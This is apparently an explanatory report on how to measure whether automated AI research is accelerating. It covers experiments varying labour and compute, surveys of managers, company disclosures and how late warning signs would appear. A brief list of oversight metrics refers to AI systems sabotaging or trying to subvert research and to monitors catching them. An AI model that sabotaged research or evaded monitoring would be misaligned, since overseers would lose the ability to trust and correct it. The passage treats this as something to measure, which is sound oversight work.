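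Doubling the number of researchers while holding compute fixed would test whether a shortage of experiments limits progress. If researchers account for a third of research effort and λ is 0.6, doubling them would raise the rate of discovery by only 15%. Progress at an automated laboratory with a fixed number of experiments would then accelerate only if β were below 0.2, which is about the value Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips.

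AI's share of useful ideas is harder to measure, since someone has to decide what counts as an idea and who had it. A company could take its latest training method, remove one change at a time to measure how much each one helps, and look up who proposed it. If AI supplied nearly all of these gains at a laboratory and the pace still hadn't risen, that would be the clearest evidence against an acceleration, because little would be left to automate.

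METR's speedrun study compared the returns to spending on agents working alone with the returns to spending on people. Cunningham and colleagues would also like to see the returns for people and agents working together. If people and agents together keep improving at budgets where agents alone have stalled, human work still limits progress.

### Giving teams different amounts of labour and compute

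In 2025, Ho and Whitfill argued that researchers had already learned most of what they could from the existing data on returns to research, and that experiments were the best way to learn more. They proposed, among other things, measuring how much progress comes from better data and how much from better algorithms. Historical records can't show this well because new models usually change both. An experimenter could train an old design on new data and a new design on old data. If data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, although that also depends on whether AI systems can produce the data.

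One test would be whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers need much less compute. But a test at frontier scale needs as much compute as a frontier training run, so very few organisations could carry it out.

The most direct test of the compute bottleneck is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well, but say this would be expensive. A rough calculation shows why. If the results of equally well-funded teams often differ by a factor of about 1.6, a company would need around 200 ordinary teams and 200 teams twice as large to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% gain from doubling the staff. With five people in each ordinary team, that is 3,000 researchers, and frontier companies employ only thousands.

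Doubling the staff is also too small a change to show how well thinking can replace experiments. The table uses the earlier formula to show how many times larger research effort becomes when only the thinking grows.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 2x the thinking | 100x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 |

The three cases differ by less than 10% when the amount of thinking doubles, which is too small a difference for any realistic experiment on human teams to detect. They differ enormously when the amount of thinking increases a hundredfold, but no company can give a team a hundred times as many people.

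### Cheaper substitutes

An experiment can, however, give a team a hundred times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour for this kind of experiment. In most of METR's speedrun tests, which cost up to $10,000 each, the agents' work accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the cost. A test with a hundred times as much AI labour would therefore cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000, plus the cost of the experiments. That is expensive for one result, but a handful of runs might be enough to distinguish the three cases.

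If a hundred times as many agents achieved little more, they might have lacked the compute to run enough experiments, or they might all have had the same ideas, as Prime Intellect's models tended to. Giving some of the larger groups more compute would help to distinguish these explanations. If the extra agents then became useful, compute was the constraint. The answer would apply only to the model tested, because a better one might plan its experiments well enough to need fewer.

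An even easier method, proposed by Cunningham and colleagues, is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose they answer 15%, 32% and 52%. Doubling both inputs multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^λ, so a 52% gain means λ is about 0.6. The other two answers show how much each input contributes. Together, the separate gains multiply to the combined gain (1.15 × 1.32 ≈ 1.52), as they would if σ were 1. If managers expected more from doubling both than the separate gains imply, their answers would suggest that researchers and compute are complements, and that a shortage of compute would be a serious obstacle.

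A survey like this would cost almost nothing, and it would be useful to know whether managers at different companies agree. But the managers would be guessing, because nobody has doubled one input while holding the other fixed. A manager who wants more chips also has a reason to say chips are the problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. The survey seems worth doing as a first look, with the agent experiment as a check.

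To measure how strong the feedback loop is today, Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to productivity. Some researchers could use the newest model and others an older one. Nobody would have to work without AI, which could avoid the problem that stopped METR's new trial. If the models were ten ECI points apart, the threshold of 0.15 per point would imply a 4.5-fold difference in research effort, while the estimated 9% per point would imply a 2.4-fold difference. A trial could distinguish those more easily than the effects of a single point. However, it would have to measure finished research and convert the gain for people into a gain for the whole research effort.

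### Data the companies already have

Some of the most useful evidence requires no experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* mainly calls for better estimates of algorithmic efficiency, starting with the training compute of models released since 2024. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined.

Estimates of recent gains at several scales would be particularly helpful, because they would show whether those gains depend on ever larger training runs. A company could test this by training small models with its methods from successive years, for a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model.

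Cunningham and colleagues also ask how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and how each part changes over time. Outsiders need these shares to estimate r and the current strength of the feedback loop. Staff numbers would be more useful if companies separated researchers from engineers and senior people from junior ones. For total spending, each company would also need to publish its own price index.

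*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Eight bear on the pace of progress. The table's information on what the companies now publish comes partly from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which reviewed the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI.

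| Metric | Public figures so far |
|---|---|
| AI performance on AI research tasks | Companies publish these routinely |
| Performance of AI alone, people alone, and both together | A few studies, mostly from outside the companies |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of capability | Outside estimates, which differ widely |
| Staff reports of AI use and productivity | Anthropic's polls |
| How researchers divide their time | Not among the figures that Bodkin and colleagues list |
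| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Outside estimates of total staff |
| How compute is divided among research activities | OpenAI's growth in the share used for internal coding, without the share itself |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Outside estimates, with no series over time |

The other six metrics concern oversight:

- how often monitoring catches an AI system told to sabotage research
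- how often models misbehave in tests
- how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions
- how many defects AI-generated work contains
- how often AI systems try to subvert real research
- what they may do without human approval

These matter mainly for safety, but the number of defects also affects the pace of progress, because flawed work has to be redone or makes the next model worse.

Bodkin and colleagues add that OpenAI reports how quickly researchers run experiments and how often people have to intervene in agents' tasks, and that Anthropic reports the resources its agents use. These figures provide information about automation, but they don't show whether discoveries are getting harder to make or how much an additional AI researcher contributes when experiments are scarce.

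The missing figures aren't especially hard to collect. In the paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues expect that companies already track their compute closely, and consider its share of research spending straightforward to calculate. The obstacle is secrecy, because a detailed breakdown of compute could help competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report such figures to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as industry totals. Totals might even be better than individual companies' figures for estimating r, since companies learn from one another.

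Voluntary figures also have a selection problem. A company may publish strong results to attract customers and staff, and leave out weak ones. It might also understate automation if it fears government intervention. In their September paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues call current reporting "incomplete and uneven" and propose standard reporting requirements, with access for independent auditors. Standard definitions would help even if every company were honest, because two companies can classify the same task differently.

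### Figures that would rise either way

Evidence can separate the two views only if it is much more likely under one than under the other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an acceleration is coming. She also thinks AI's share of new code had a 95% chance of rising this year if an acceleration is coming, and a 90% chance if it isn't. When the share does rise, her probability of an acceleration goes up to 51%. A result with a 60% chance if an acceleration is coming and a 15% chance if it isn't would have raised it to 80%.

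The share of code written by AI is a weak signal for this reason. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes at least 75% of their new code, but most of the rise to that level happened while the industry's ECI scores kept to their existing trend. The share also can't go above 100%, so it will soon stop changing whether or not research speeds up. The amount of code has no such limit, but it is a poor measure of its value. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, was processing 275 million saved changes a week by mid-2026, but nobody knows how many of them mattered.

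Benchmark records have a similar weakness, because models would keep setting them even if the pace of progress were constant. Individual tests also become useless once models master them. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, the success rate was about 20% in 2024, and models had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Benchmark scores would be more informative if companies published the training compute behind each one.

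### How late the evidence would arrive

The most convincing evidence of an acceleration would be seeing progress speed up, but by then there might be little time left to respond. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that A starts by tripling each year, λ is 0.6 and r is 1.9. If each doubling of A adds 4.5 points to the ECI, the ECI would take about 1.7 years to rise above the 90% interval that Epoch AI gives for its September 2026 trend. Algorithmic progress would already be more than twice as fast as at the start, and just over a year later it would be ten times as fast.

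Under the faster assumptions in Chan and colleagues' September paper, the score would leave the interval after about a year, and the tenfold pace would follow less than six months later. Both calculations understate how long outside observers would take to notice the change, because they assume that the best model is always public and that the uncertainty in the trend doesn't grow as the trend extends into the future. In practice, companies use new models internally before release.

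Internal data could provide an earlier warning. In the slower example, algorithmic progress is 20% faster after about six months, so a company able to measure a change of that size could notice it more than a year before it showed in the public trend. But the March paper acknowledges that most of its metrics describe automation that has already happened. It also warns that removing the last human bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. For example, if every task is indispensable, raising the share of tasks that AI can do from 98% to 99% doubles the limit on research speed, from 50 to 100 times the human pace.

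Waiting for full automation would also be risky. METR's review criticises Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI systems do all of it. Measuring the feedback loop's individual links is more useful, because researchers can do it before the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They would have to repeat the measurements with each new generation of models, since a newer generation could make the loop strong enough.

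Even with better measurements, someone has to decide what result would justify action. Bodkin and colleagues report that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which its automation metrics would trigger limits. They quote an AI researcher who doubted anyone could set a good one: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an explosion. A sensitive threshold would also produce false alarms, as it might have during the brief jump in ECI scores in early 2026.
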